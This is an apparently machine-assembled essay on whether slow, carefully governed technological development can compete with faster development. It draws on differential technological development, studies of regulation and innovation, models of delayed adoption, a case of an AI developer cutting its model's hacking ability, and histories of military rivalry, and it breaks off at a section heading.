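# Can slow, carefully governed technological development outcompete faster, less constrained development in the long run?

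## The question, its terms and the argument that speed wins

Differential technological development is a strategy for managing the risks of new technology by delaying dangerous technologies and hastening beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. A government following it might fund vaccines and disease sensors while holding back work that would make biological weapons easier to produce. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the strategy in 2002, but the practice is much older. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds a possible first case in the school of Mo Zi in China's Warring States period, whose members tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught threatened cities how to defend themselves.

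Delay has disadvantages, though, because societies compete. A cautious society checks, limits or sequences new technologies before letting them spread, while a fast society adopts them with few prior checks. If a cautious society's fast neighbours grow richer and better armed, they may conquer it, outgrow it or leave it little choice but to copy them. Anyone who recommends caution therefore has to explain how a society could practise it for generations and still have influence at the end.

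### Bostrom's strategy and Nielsen's objection

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, described the strategy as slowing the "implementation of dangerous technologies" and speeding up that of beneficial ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) presents this definition alongside Bostrom's 2019 version, which refers to developing technologies rather than implementing them. The later version singles out technologies that raise or lower existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects, and includes protection against natural as well as man-made dangers.

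Bostrom's pessimism about bans led him to the strategy. He thought that preventing the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential is "probably impossible", provided that the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, and that the technology needs neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal if the ban covers a tiny machine that copies itself in the wild. Bostrom thought people can still influence how quickly technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order.

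In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the underlying idea the technological completion conjecture. It holds that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease. *Differential technological development*, an introduction posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage and Bostrom's reply to those who infer that steering is futile. He argues that even if a technology is certain to arrive, it matters when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. Sandberg gives the example of vaccines. He sees no strong reason why they had to come after long-range sea voyages, and if they had come first, the New World could have escaped its massive pandemics.

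Nielsen thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too easily. He compares them to house locks, which are worth fitting even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He adds that opposition to nuclear power seems to have made some kinds of nuclear technology too expensive to develop, even without an outright legal ban. If so, a technology's commercial potential depends partly on public opinion, and a society is more able to refuse technologies than Bostrom's wording suggests.

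His more damaging objection is that it is often unclear which technologies count as protective. Many analysts argued that the shield against long-range missiles that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States, though it seemed plainly defensive, would upset the balance of deterrence between the two superpowers, because a country safe from retaliation would be more able, and more likely, to strike first. Nielsen also points out that Bostrom's own 2002 list of technologies worth promoting included surveillance and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). He suspects that few people today would consider work on superintelligence to be safety work.

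Nielsen accepts that some technologies plainly belong in the category, such as flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft. The difficulty is judging the long-run effects of new technologies, where the strategy is meant to be most useful. He suggests a modest remedy, which is to have evaluators with different outlooks judge each line of work independently and keep reassessing it. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful in *Differential technology development*, and find that anticipating a technology's effects and changing its timing are both sometimes viable. Because they are only sometimes viable, a cautious society can accept all the disadvantages of delay and still delay the wrong technology.

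### How fast the world moves, and who keeps up

People often confuse two questions about speed. The first is how fast the world as a whole should develop technology. Economists have modelled this choice, and in one such model, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), restraint today preserves the option of stopping later. The second is whether one cautious society can stay competitive with faster ones. Everyone might be better off if all countries slowed down, even if any country that slowed down alone would fall behind. The competitive objection to caution therefore applies only to a country that slows down alone. It does not weaken the case for a slower world, though competition does make a slower world harder to achieve. Bostrom raised this difficulty in 2002, asking what safety a majority of countries would gain by outlawing a destructive form of nanotechnology if "less scrupulous countries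 decide to forge ahead regardless".

Brian Tomasik, who advocates slowing down, recommends more philosophy, social science and international cooperation before humanity acquires more powerful tools in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013). In a section headed "Idealism meets competitive constraints", he considers the objection that economic competition, power politics and other evolutionary pressures drive the future, so it may be naive to hope for much from changing people's minds. He accepts much of this, noting that lobbyists, donors and opinion polls constrain even political leaders. But he thinks the pressures leave some leeway, and he cites the founders of the major religions as people whose influence on history was immense but far from inevitable.

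Tomasik also warns against "selective reflectiveness". If the people chasing fast breakthroughs carry on at the same pace while everyone else slows down to think, that could make matters worse, because the thoughtful would have less chance of winning the race. He wants attitudes to change across all parties in all countries.

He applies the worry to a case in which the United States slows its technological growth and China does not. Writing in 2013, he thought it could be slightly worse for China to control the future, because its government was more authoritarian and it showed less concern for animals. But he guessed that this consideration was very small compared with the direct effects of faster technological growth worldwide. He reasoned that most civilian technology crosses borders and that China might reach American levels of humane concern within a few decades. The United States also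 tended to set the pace in military technology, so he thought slowing down would probably ease the pressure on other countries.

Tomasik states the competitive problem but largely sets it aside, based on what he says is a guess. His reasoning also depends on who slows down. The leading military power may calm its rivals by slowing down, but a country in fifth place that does the same doesn't change anyone else's plans. He is also weighing outcomes for the whole planet, and a government that expects to lose its independence will not be much comforted that the global effect is small.

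### Four meanings of "outcompete"

Whether a cautious society loses depends on what counts as losing. It may survive, keeping its people and its independence. It may keep its relative power, meaning its share of the world's wealth and arms. Other societies may copy its practices, even if it does not grow. Or it may shape the final outcome, meaning the institutions and values that remain once the contest is over.

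Bostrom drew part of this distinction in an appendix on the far future, where he worried about beings who spend some of their resources on valuable but unproductive "hobbies". More single-minded competitors might leave the hobbyists with an ever smaller fraction of all resources, or might drive them to extinction. He argued that the outcome depends on whether anyone enforces property rights almost perfectly. The nearest equivalent for states is a secure border, because a country safe from invasion can fall far behind and still govern itself.

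Britain's industrial history shows how the meanings diverge. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) describes how Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad, where they helped new industries start in Europe and the United States. Britain survived and much of the world copied its methods, but it lost ground as a power, and by 1900 the United States made more manufactured goods than Britain did.

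Advocates of differential technological development need caution to spread, or at least to influence the outcome, because a cautious society's survival would achieve little by itself. A small country that bans a dangerous technology and lives on in peace has protected nobody if its larger neighbours build it.

### The argument

The case that speed wins has four premises.

1. Careful governance slows invention and adoption.
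2. Technology gives power, with which fast societies displace cautious ones or force them to copy.
3. Advances spread by imitation and outlive their makers, so the fall of a fast society does not undo them.
4. The harm done by speed comes too late, or is too widely shared, for cautious societies to pull ahead.

Therefore, in the long run, speed wins.

Few people would dispute premise 1 as a general tendency, since tests and approvals take time. The size of the effect is more open to dispute, and some careful governance has the opposite effect. Tomasik notes that forecasting tournaments and prediction markets, which might improve a society's collective judgement, would also indirectly speed up its technology.

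Premise 2 is an old idea. Schmookler (1984), in *The Parable of the Tribes*, imagines several tribes living within reach of one another, all peaceful except one. The ambitious tribe destroys one neighbour, absorbs another and drives a third into a poor and remote refuge. A fourth resists, and to succeed it has to become more like its enemy. In every case the ways of power spread. The tribe that resists keeps its land and independence but gives up the peaceful way of life it was defending. Selection between societies is the process by which some societies' practices spread and others' disappear through conquest, unequal growth or copying. It could end caution in the same way, even if every cautious people survived. Schmookler calls the selection for power extremely important, but he does not think it is the only force in history. Antibiotics, fine silks and the idea of liberty can also spread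 because people want them.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who write for a company that aims to automate all work, defend a stronger version of the argument. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides, that bans only delay them, and that a nation that declines to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind. They then narrow the claim. Nuclear power was easy to restrict, they say, because coal and gas do much the same job. They concede that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", and explain that any competitive gain from it would take many decades to appear. The narrowed claim covers only technologies that give quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. This is a scope condition, a circumstance that must hold for an argument to apply, and a great many technologies do not meet it.

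In *Technocalvinism*, Drago complains that nothing could refute the narrowed claim, because its defenders can dismiss any technology a society passed up as not decisive. His best counterexample is renewable energy, which investors and governments kept alive through years when it could not compete with fossil fuels on price. The example shows that deliberate effort can change which technologies mature first, but it is weaker evidence about competition between countries, because a country could have helped make solar panels cheap for the whole world and gained nothing on its competitors.

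Premise 3 is that rivals and successors keep using what a fallen society invented, a pattern one can call the inheritance of advances. If inventions instead disappeared with the societies that made them, cautious societies could wait for their faster neighbours to collapse. The pattern has exceptions, and Drago points out that the Roman recipe for concrete was lost for most of two millennia. Premise 3 is also in tension with premise 2. Where copying is easy, a cautious society can adopt a technology after others have tested it, so it gives up much less power by waiting. The argument therefore works only if advances spread easily enough to outlive the societies that made them, but slowly enough that late adopters lose power.

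Premise 4 concerns who bears the damage. A technology might bring a small benefit B to the country that develops it and a larger total harm H to everybody. If someone else would develop it anyway, a country that refrains still suffers the harm but misses the benefit. Bostrom describes this incentive in *Superintelligence*, where he tries to explain why researchers call funding cuts futile but almost never say the same of funding increases.

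Suppose there are twenty countries, the developer's benefit B is 1, and the total harm H is 10, spread evenly so that each country bears 0.5. The world loses 9 overall, but the developer ends up 0.5 ahead of where it started and every other country 0.5 behind. The gap between them is 1, which equals B. A harm that falls equally on every country does not affect this gap, however large the harm is. If the developer had to bear the whole 10, it would end up 9 behind where it started, and a cautious neighbour would overtake it without doing anything.

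The answer therefore depends largely on whether the disasters that speed brings are local collapses, which ruin only the society that caused them, or shared collapses, which ruin cautious and fast societies alike. Local collapses favour caution if they come before the fast society has conquered or converted its neighbours. Their frequency is hard to estimate from history, partly because of survivorship bias, the error of judging a strategy by the cases that survived to be observed. If the collapse is shared, speed would win only in relative power and only for a time, because fast societies would stay ahead until the collapse ruined everyone.

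## What careful governance costs and what it buys

The argument's first premise is that careful governance slows invention and adoption. How much it slows them depends partly on which of the four main methods of governing is used.

A moratorium stops all work on a technology, or all use of it, until someone lifts the ban. The society gets none of the benefits and its engineers get no practice. Approval before use, the usual arrangement for new medicines, lets research continue but keeps a product off the market until a regulator has examined the test results. The tests and paperwork cause a visible delay, and their expense also deters some people from starting. Under liability after harm, anyone can sell a new product immediately but has to pay if it injures people. This causes no formal delay, though fear of lawsuits can have a similar effect. Galasso and Luo found that patenting on implants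 fell by 35 percent after a potential extension of product liability law.

Differential technological development relies on sequencing, which means introducing protective technologies first. A society that does this may be as inventive as one that doesn't, because researchers who leave a dangerous project can work on a protective one. People drove cars for decades before seat belts became common, and developing seat belts earlier wouldn't have delayed the car. But sequencing puts a society at a disadvantage when rivals can turn the delayed technology into wealth or weapons.

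### What studies of regulation have found

French labour law provides a fairly clean measure of how a regulatory burden affects invention. A firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of its payroll, establish a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. A firm with 49 employees has none of these duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen reasoned in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* that the rules should discourage invention most in firms just below the threshold, because a successful invention would make them grow past it.

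Researchers followed 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007. Larger firms were generally more likely to hold patents, but the share with patents dipped among firms with just under 50 employees. Since firms of that size might differ in other ways, the researchers ran a second test on manufacturers that exported, using changes in foreign demand for the products each firm already sold abroad. On average, a 10 percent larger market led to about 1.1 percent more patents. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded far less than other firms of similar size.

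Aghion and his co-authors then used a model of the whole economy to estimate the total cost. The rules worked like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduced innovation by about 5.7 percent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. After fifty years at the lower rate, a country would be about 5 percent poorer than it would have been at the higher rate. That is a real loss, but it is very unlikely to make a country lose its independence.

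The losses also fell entirely on incremental patents. If a firm near the threshold innovated, it had reason to try for something big, since a small success would bring all the new duties and little extra revenue. If radical inventions matter most in rivalry between countries, the competitive disadvantage is smaller still. But Griffith and Macartney, who compared the subsidiaries of multinational companies in different countries, found that job protection reduced radical innovation and left incremental innovation unchanged. French labour law was not written to make technology safer, so the French study shows how a general burden on firms affects invention but leaves open how safety testing would affect it.

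The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, is a closer example because it restricts what a technology may do. Since May 2018, it has required app developers, among others, to protect personal data and get users' consent before processing it. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store when the law took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47.2 percent.

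Many of the missing apps would have had few users. But developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that deters half the launches also deters many apps that would have succeeded. The number of new apps that reached ten thousand installations within a year fell almost as much as the number of launches. Janßen and her co-authors estimated that in the long run the law would reduce consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what they pay, by 32 percent. Apps did become less intrusive, though this partly continued an earlier trend.

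A response from the University of Oxford (2022) disputes that the law caused the exits. Google had begun its first large clear-out of outdated apps at about the same time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared from its store on a single day, over a month before the law took effect. The number in Apple's store held steady through the spring of 2018. Google had also changed how it reviewed new apps and ranked them in search, which might explain some of the fall in launches.

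This criticism makes it hard to accept one third as the law's effect. A 2019 survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues does not depend on counting apps in the store. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided against launching an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business, so it may understate the damage. It still suggests that the law led some developers to withdraw apps or not launch them, though the effect was probably well below the headline estimate.

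Even a large compliance cost would not necessarily have put European developers at a disadvantage, because the law applies to any firm that processes the personal data of EU residents, including American developers with European users. A society with a large market can make foreign competitors share the cost of its regulations, but it cannot use market access to constrain a foreign army in the same way.

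### Rules that may help innovation

In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that some regulations, such as environmental rules, can encourage innovation. This idea, the Porter hypothesis, has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a well-designed rule leads firms to invent ways to comply. For example, a factory that has to cut its emissions may develop a better filter. In the strong form, the inventions earn or save firms more than the rule costs them, perhaps because the factory discovers it had been wasting fuel. Only the strong form would make a cautious society more competitive in the ordinary sense.

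Research on labour law provides some indirect support for the weak form. Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, whose studies Aghion and colleagues review, found that stronger protection against dismissal increased innovation in four rich countries and across American states. They argue that employees put more effort into inventing when their employer can't use the threat of dismissal to deny them the rewards. Yet Autor, Kerr and Kugler, who studied the same changes in state law, found that productivity and employment fell. A rule can therefore increase innovation and still leave firms worse off. Evidence from Spain counts against even the weak form, since innovation rose there after the government relaxed a labour rule that, like the French one, depended on firm size.

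Rules can also widen adoption by making a product easier to trust. Airline passengers can't inspect the aircraft, so they depend on somebody else having certified it. The two largest app stores offer a rough comparison. Apple reviewed apps by hand and charged developers $99 a year, while Google relied on automated review and charged $25 once. Apple's store had about two million apps in 2018, while Google's had more than 3.5 million the year before. Yet Apple devices accounted for roughly two thirds of what users of the two platforms spent on apps.

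Apple's customers may have had more money, so this comparison is weak evidence that checks attract users. Google's clear-out is a slightly better test. Its store lost more than a million apps during 2018, yet downloads were about 16 percent higher at the end of that year than a year earlier, according to the University of Oxford response. The number of Android users was growing by about 12 percent a year, which explains most of the increase. Stricter checks don't seem to have driven users away, but this doesn't show that they brought users in.

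### What people could do with more time

If caution does slow development, a cautious society needs to gain something in return. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2013 that slower economic growth might be good for AI safety. He thought that safe AI would depend more on mathematics and deep insights, which researchers have to work out in sequence because each step depends on the last. He thought developers could build unsafe AI by dividing the work among many people, combining the pieces and adding computing power. Economic growth pays for more researchers and computers, so he expected it to speed up unsafe AI more.

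Suppose that safe AI takes thirty years of sequential work, however many people join in, and unsafe AI takes 600 team-years that any number of teams can share. With 30 teams, unsafe AI arrives in twenty years, before safe AI. If a slower economy supports only 15 teams, unsafe AI takes forty years and safe AI arrives first. Yudkowsky asked whether a conscientious person should avoid chances to speed up the world economy. He did not recommend trying to slow it, which he thought would have little effect and carry its own risks.

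One commenter objected that the reasoning depended on a long list of claims, and put the chance that all of them were true below 1 percent. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look improbable by breaking one route to it into many steps and ignoring the other routes. Another commenter pointed out that a slowdown affecting all research equally would postpone the result without changing which project finished first. In the example, the thirty years of sequential work would also stretch to sixty. The argument therefore depends largely on whether growth only adds teams or also speeds up each step, as better computers and faster peer review might.

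Other commenters said that a society left poorer by stagnation might become more bitter and less willing to cooperate, and might take greater technological risks to get growth back. One thought that a cold war between the United States and China would slow the economy while greatly speeding up research with military uses. Rivalry seems to be the most serious problem for a cautious society, because a country that slows down alone has fewer safety researchers, while most of the dangerous projects continue elsewhere.

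Katja Grace, who writes about AI risk, has argued that care may be worth more than speed even if there is no chance of extinction. Early choices may determine which of many possible futures people can still reach. Grace expects, for instance, that events would unfold very differently if the first AI systems with roughly human abilities were copies of human brains rather than language models. People who hurry accept the first available future, which may be far from the best.

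One reader asked how slowing down would make development more careful, and how more care would lead to better outcomes. This reader had studied the history of technology in some depth and had seen no sign of a trade-off between speed and good results. Others answered that first designs are seldom the best and that early choices can persist, as the QWERTY keyboard has. Some also questioned who would choose the better future, since people disagree about what it would be, and worried that people might lose freedoms if a delay were coordinated.

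There is a good case for faster development where people can easily correct mistakes. Fast adoption then reveals problems sooner, and a society that makes ten reversible errors may learn more than one that spends the same years trying to avoid them. The case is much weaker where the harm is irreversible.

### Learning before the harm becomes permanent

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model this concern in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Each sector of their model economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how advanced the technology has become, and some of those sectors can't switch back.

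Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each quiet year is mild evidence that it isn't. Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, and let λ be the rate at which it would arrive. While nothing happens, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). Acemoglu and Lensman's example starts with μ at 20 percent and an average wait of twenty years, so λ is 0.05. The formula then gives a μ of about 8 percent after twenty quiet years and about 3 percent after forty.

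A sector should switch when the extra output it would get now is larger than the loss it risks. In the simplest version, where the new technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is:

N − O > μλη × [O/(r − g) + (δ − 1)N/(r − G)]

N and O are a sector's current output under the new and old technologies, and G and g are their growth rates. Society discounts the future at rate r. A disaster does damage equal to δ times the new technology's output, and η is the chance that a sector can't switch back. The left side is the immediate gain. On the right, μλη is the rate at which a disaster would strike and trap the sector, and the bracket is everything the sector would then lose, including the output it could have had from the old technology.

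As μ falls and the new technology improves, more sectors meet the condition, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, that half the sectors can't switch back, that the old technology grows by 2 percent a year and that the discount rate is 4 percent. Full adoption should then take about forty years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost sixty if it grows by 3.8 percent.

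A better technology warrants a longer wait for two reasons. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, and when growth is nearly as high as the discount rate, most of the value lies in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses little by comparison. The condition still implies that the first sectors should adopt the faster technology after about nine years, against about eighteen for the slower one, but the faster technology's most dangerous uses have to wait longer. If the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

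Private firms move too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. In one illustration, a firm counts only the square root of the damage to society, so it treats a damage of 4 as 2. With the same numbers as before, firms would complete the switch more than a decade too early. A tax on using the technology, set separately for each sector, could correct this. Where regulators can't set such taxes, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with low potential damage choose freely and the others wait until a set date. This form of sequencing by use lets society get much of the benefit of a new technology without waiting for its most dangerous applications to become safe.

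The argument for waiting relies on the assumption that people learn about the danger over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that people might learn more from early use, which would favour trials in a few sectors. Their model also has a single planner and no rival societies, so it leaves out the power a country could lose by waiting while its neighbours adopted the technology immediately, and what it could learn by watching them.

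### Removing one dangerous ability

A recent decision by Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, gives some idea of what a developer gives up under a much narrower restriction. In October 2026 it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight AI model, whose files anyone can download, run and modify. The developer can't recall the files once they have spread, so any harm from releasing them is close to irreversible. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want its open releases to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

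Moonshot AI tested the effect of the cuts by having two versions of the model try to exploit real software flaws. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 percent, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. On a separate test of AI coding agents, the released model scored 65.7 percent, compared with 66.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

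The model also did well against its direct competitors. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index of general ability on 3 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, ahead of Amazon's Ergo at 323. The best closed model scored 368, and a closed model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. Measuring exactly how much the restriction reduced the model's performance would require comparing the two versions of Kimi on ordinary work. The ranking does show that the loss was too small to take away Moonshot's lead among open-weight developers.

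The restriction was mild, however. Kimi K3, the previous model, had solved only 33.3 percent of the hacking tasks, and the new model solved more than twice that share even after the cuts. Moonshot had trained the new model much more heavily, and skill at writing software probably carries over to breaking it. Lowering the score to the old level might have meant giving up some general coding ability, which the companies compete on. In models of races between developers, that kind of safety measure slows a developer down.

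The benefit of the restriction also depended on other companies. Constantin reports that, by Moonshot's count, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved 85.7 percent of the same tasks, so an attacker dissatisfied with Kimi could download a slightly better tool. A week before the launch, the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that use AI to find software vulnerabilities. If the final rules cover open-weight models, they could hold DeepSeek to limits that Moonshot has so far adopted on its own.

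## How rivalry between societies favours faster adoption

The argument's second premise is that technology gives power, and that fast societies use this power to displace cautious ones or force them to copy. A country that gives up a weapon or an industry may have less freedom to be careful than Moonshot, which could remove some of its model's hacking ability and still lead the other open-weight developers.

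### How competition could select for speed

The political scientist Allan Dafoe calls his version of this premise military-economic adaptationism. It belongs to his partial defence of technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars mostly use the term "technological determinism" to dismiss one another's claims. People design, buy and regulate every machine, so a determinist has to explain why they don't simply choose a different path. Dafoe's explanation is that military and economic competition puts people who make some of those choices at a disadvantage.

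Societies differ in their tools and institutions, often for reasons unrelated to power, such as religion or a ruler's tastes. They compete for land, trade and security, and some combinations of tools and institutions produce more wealth and stronger armies than others. A society with a better combination may conquer its neighbours, outgrow them or frighten them into copying it. After this has happened enough times, the surviving societies have similar technology, even if nobody wanted that outcome.

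Unequal growth changes the relative size of two economies slowly unless the difference in growth rates is large. If two countries start out equal and one grows by 3 percent a year while the other grows by 2 percent, the first will be about twice the size of the second after 70 years. With a difference as small as the one Aghion and colleagues attributed to French labour rules, this would take about 700 years. Conquest can happen much faster, and threatened societies can start copying their rivals before any fighting begins.

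Dafoe thinks technological determinists and their critics can both be right, depending mainly on the scale of analysis. When landowners, investors and ministers argue over railways in one parliament, the decision could go either way, but over a century every industrial power built them. Competition may leave a single government free to refuse a technology for decades and still determine what most governments eventually do.

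Military-economic adaptationism is a special case of sociotechnical selectionism, a broader theory in which other pressures, such as fashion or moral conviction, can also determine which technologies spread. Military and economic competition outweighs these other pressures only if it threatens societies badly enough, and only for technologies that affect its outcome.

### Two centuries of technology adoption

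If rivalry pushes countries to adopt technology, adoption should speed up when rivalry grows stronger. Milner and Solstad tested this in *Technological Change and the International System*, using data on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and computers, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They started with an existing dataset of how much of each technology a country used each year, such as kilometres of track or numbers of telephones, and added about 16,000 newer observations. They measured adoption as yearly growth in units per person. They stopped counting a technology once its use began to fall in the leading country, so that a country that sent fewer telegrams after getting telephones would not appear less advanced.

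Rivalry is hard to measure, so Milner and Solstad used the concentration of power among states as a proxy. They expected rivalry to be weaker when a few countries hold most of the power. In their model, a country that is much weaker than its opponent backs down in a dispute, even if its army becomes slightly stronger. When countries are closely matched, a small gain in strength can lift a country past several possible opponents, so governments have more reason to support new technology.

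To calculate concentration, they took each country's share of the world's total population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use, and averaged the six shares. If s is a country's average share and n is the number of countries, then:

concentration = √[(Σs² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

The result is 0 if all countries have equal shares and 1 if one country has everything. In a world of four countries, shares of 40, 20, 20 and 20 percent give a concentration of 0.2, while shares of 55, 15, 15 and 15 percent give 0.4. The real figure moved between 0.22 and 0.42 over the two centuries.

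Adoption was faster when power was less concentrated. A one-standard-deviation fall in the concentration of power, from the average of 0.28 to 0.24, went with a rise in adoption from 4.26 to 5.6 percent a year. After twenty years, a country would use about 2.3 times as much of a technology per person as at the start at the lower rate, and three times as much at the higher rate. Concentration alone accounted for about 40 percent of the year-to-year variation in the worldwide pace of adoption. But it predicts individual cases poorly, because even the full set of variables accounted for only about 9 percent of the variation among individual countries, technologies and years.

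This result could be circular, since steel production and energy use partly measure technology. Milner and Solstad, in *Online Appendix*, recalculated concentration without them and found a slightly stronger relationship. They also found it among both major and minor powers, which suggests that a small country can't escape the pressure by staying out of great-power politics.

They examined causal order with a Granger test, which measures whether past values of one series help to predict another beyond what the second series' own past predicts. Past changes in concentration helped to predict adoption, but past adoption did not help to predict concentration, whether they looked back one year or up to four. This makes it less likely that new technology created the correlation by redistributing power in the short run. The test can't exclude a common cause, such as a war that changes the balance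 of power first and the demand for technology later, although the relationship remained when they controlled for wars. Concentration also had only a few large swings in the period, so the 188 years of data provide far fewer than 188 independent observations.

The link between concentration and rivalry is weaker than the link between concentration and adoption. In the appendix, concentration accounts for about 31 percent of the variation in the worldwide number of military disputes, but only about 1 percent of the variation in the share of countries entering one. The number of independent countries rose greatly over the period, so the total number of disputes could rise without any country becoming less secure. Milner and Solstad also mention that a more even distribution of power could speed adoption by making technology easier to get. When there are many strong countries, they find it harder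 to agree to withhold technology, and each has reason to sell to its enemies' enemies. A buyer could then adopt faster whether or not it felt threatened.

The Cold War fits poorly with a simple link between rivalry and speed. During the Cold War, countries adopted these mostly civilian technologies about 1.8 percentage points a year more slowly than the other variables would predict. The United States and the Soviet Union competed intensely, but they also cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology. A contest between two leaders may speed up weapons development without making other technologies spread faster.

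Milner and Solstad use Sweden's first railways to show how this pressure might work on a government. By 1853 the Swedish parliament had rejected state funding for more than 25 years. The state had lost money on an earlier canal, large landowners feared the political effects of industry, and some opponents warned that trains might spread cholera. Private promoters had tried to build lines and failed. Then the Crimean War broke out, and parliament soon approved large public investments. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later oversaw the financing, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s railway building took almost 15 percent of government revenue.

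Swedish politicians had known for years that railways could move troops, so the war seems to have made an old argument urgent. But the concentration of power had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845. The statistical estimate implies that this would speed adoption by less than half a percentage point a year. A war among nearby great powers probably worried Swedish politicians far more than a slight shift in the worldwide balance of power.

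The Swedish government responded by spending money, which a cautious society could also do. Milner and Solstad include prohibitive safety standards among the barriers governments can put in the way of new technology, so their theory implies that rivalry could lead governments to relax those standards. But they did not measure safety rules. A threatened country might pay for faster testing or build more of a technology it had already approved, which would increase adoption without making the country less careful.

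They also did not try to explain why some countries adopt technology faster than others, or what happens to those that fall behind. Their evidence supports the part of premise 2 about rivalry pushing many countries to speed up together, but it does not show whether cautious countries lose their independence or relative power. They found no relationship between concentration and the invention of these twenty technologies, so the pressure they describe may spread inventions without producing more of them.

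### Europe's gunpowder tournament

Conquest provides more direct evidence about what happens to societies that fall behind. Countries that were not European colonies made up only 16 percent of the world by 1914, according to the economic historian Philip Hoffman. In *The politics and economics of Europe's comparative advantage in violence* (2008), he traces this dominance to a tournament among western European rulers, who invested heavily in gunpowder weapons to win prizes such as territory and glory. The losers still had to pay for their armies and guns.

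Hoffman expanded the argument into a 2015 book, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* In his account, a tournament improves weapons only under four conditions: rulers must fight often, spend heavily on war, spend the money on gunpowder weapons rather than older ones, and be free to adopt improvements, including those of their enemies. Insight Turkey's 2017 review of the book quotes Hoffman's conclusion that western Europe met all four "without interruption", while China, Japan, India, Russia and the Ottoman Empire did not.

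Interruptions in investment mattered because small improvements add up. EH.Net's review, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, summarises Hoffman's account of China, where taxes were low, defence against nomads took priority over navies, and investment in gunpowder rose and fell. China had invented gunpowder weapons, but by the nineteenth century it could not keep British warships away from its ports.

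Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, agrees with much of this, but in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* he rejects the idea that European rulers were unusual in fighting for glory. He asks whether Alexander, Caesar or Genghis Khan glorified war any less than Louis XIV did. He also thinks the premise is unnecessary. Between 1450 and 1914 the number of independent states in Europe fell from more than 500 to around 30. He argues that in wars that dangerous, the societies that survive are those that glorify war, however common that attitude was at first.

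Turchin puts more weight on geography. Guns were of little use against the mounted archers of the Eurasian steppe, who were the main enemy of a unified China. Chinese gunpowder technology therefore improved mostly when the country broke up and its armies fought one another, and stagnated once a new dynasty took control. Western Europe lay beyond the reach of the steppe and faced no outside threat great enough to unite it, so its states kept fighting one another with guns. He thinks they pulled ahead of China in weaponry only around 1700, or perhaps as late as 1800.

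This disagreement matters for a cautious society. If Hoffman is right about glory, some of the pressure came from how Europeans brought up their princes, and a different upbringing might have reduced it. If Turchin is right, a peaceful prince would mostly have made his country easier to conquer. Turchin's list of famous conquerors shows that rulers outside Europe also sought glory, but it can't show that they were equally likely to, because it includes only rulers who went to war.

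Turchin's figures also imply that more than nine in ten of Europe's states disappeared, and many of them presumably had guns. Gunpowder spread across the continent, as premise 2 would predict, but adopting it did not guarantee a state's survival.

One reader of Turchin's review proposed a simpler explanation. The strongest power in Eurasia had changed many times, and western Europe may just have been the strongest when ships and guns first made it possible to conquer the rest of the world. Another reader replied that Turchin does explain why firearms improved steadily in one region and only intermittently in the other. But only one region has ever conquered most of the world, so it is hard to tell how much luck contributed.

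### When conflict rewards something other than innovation

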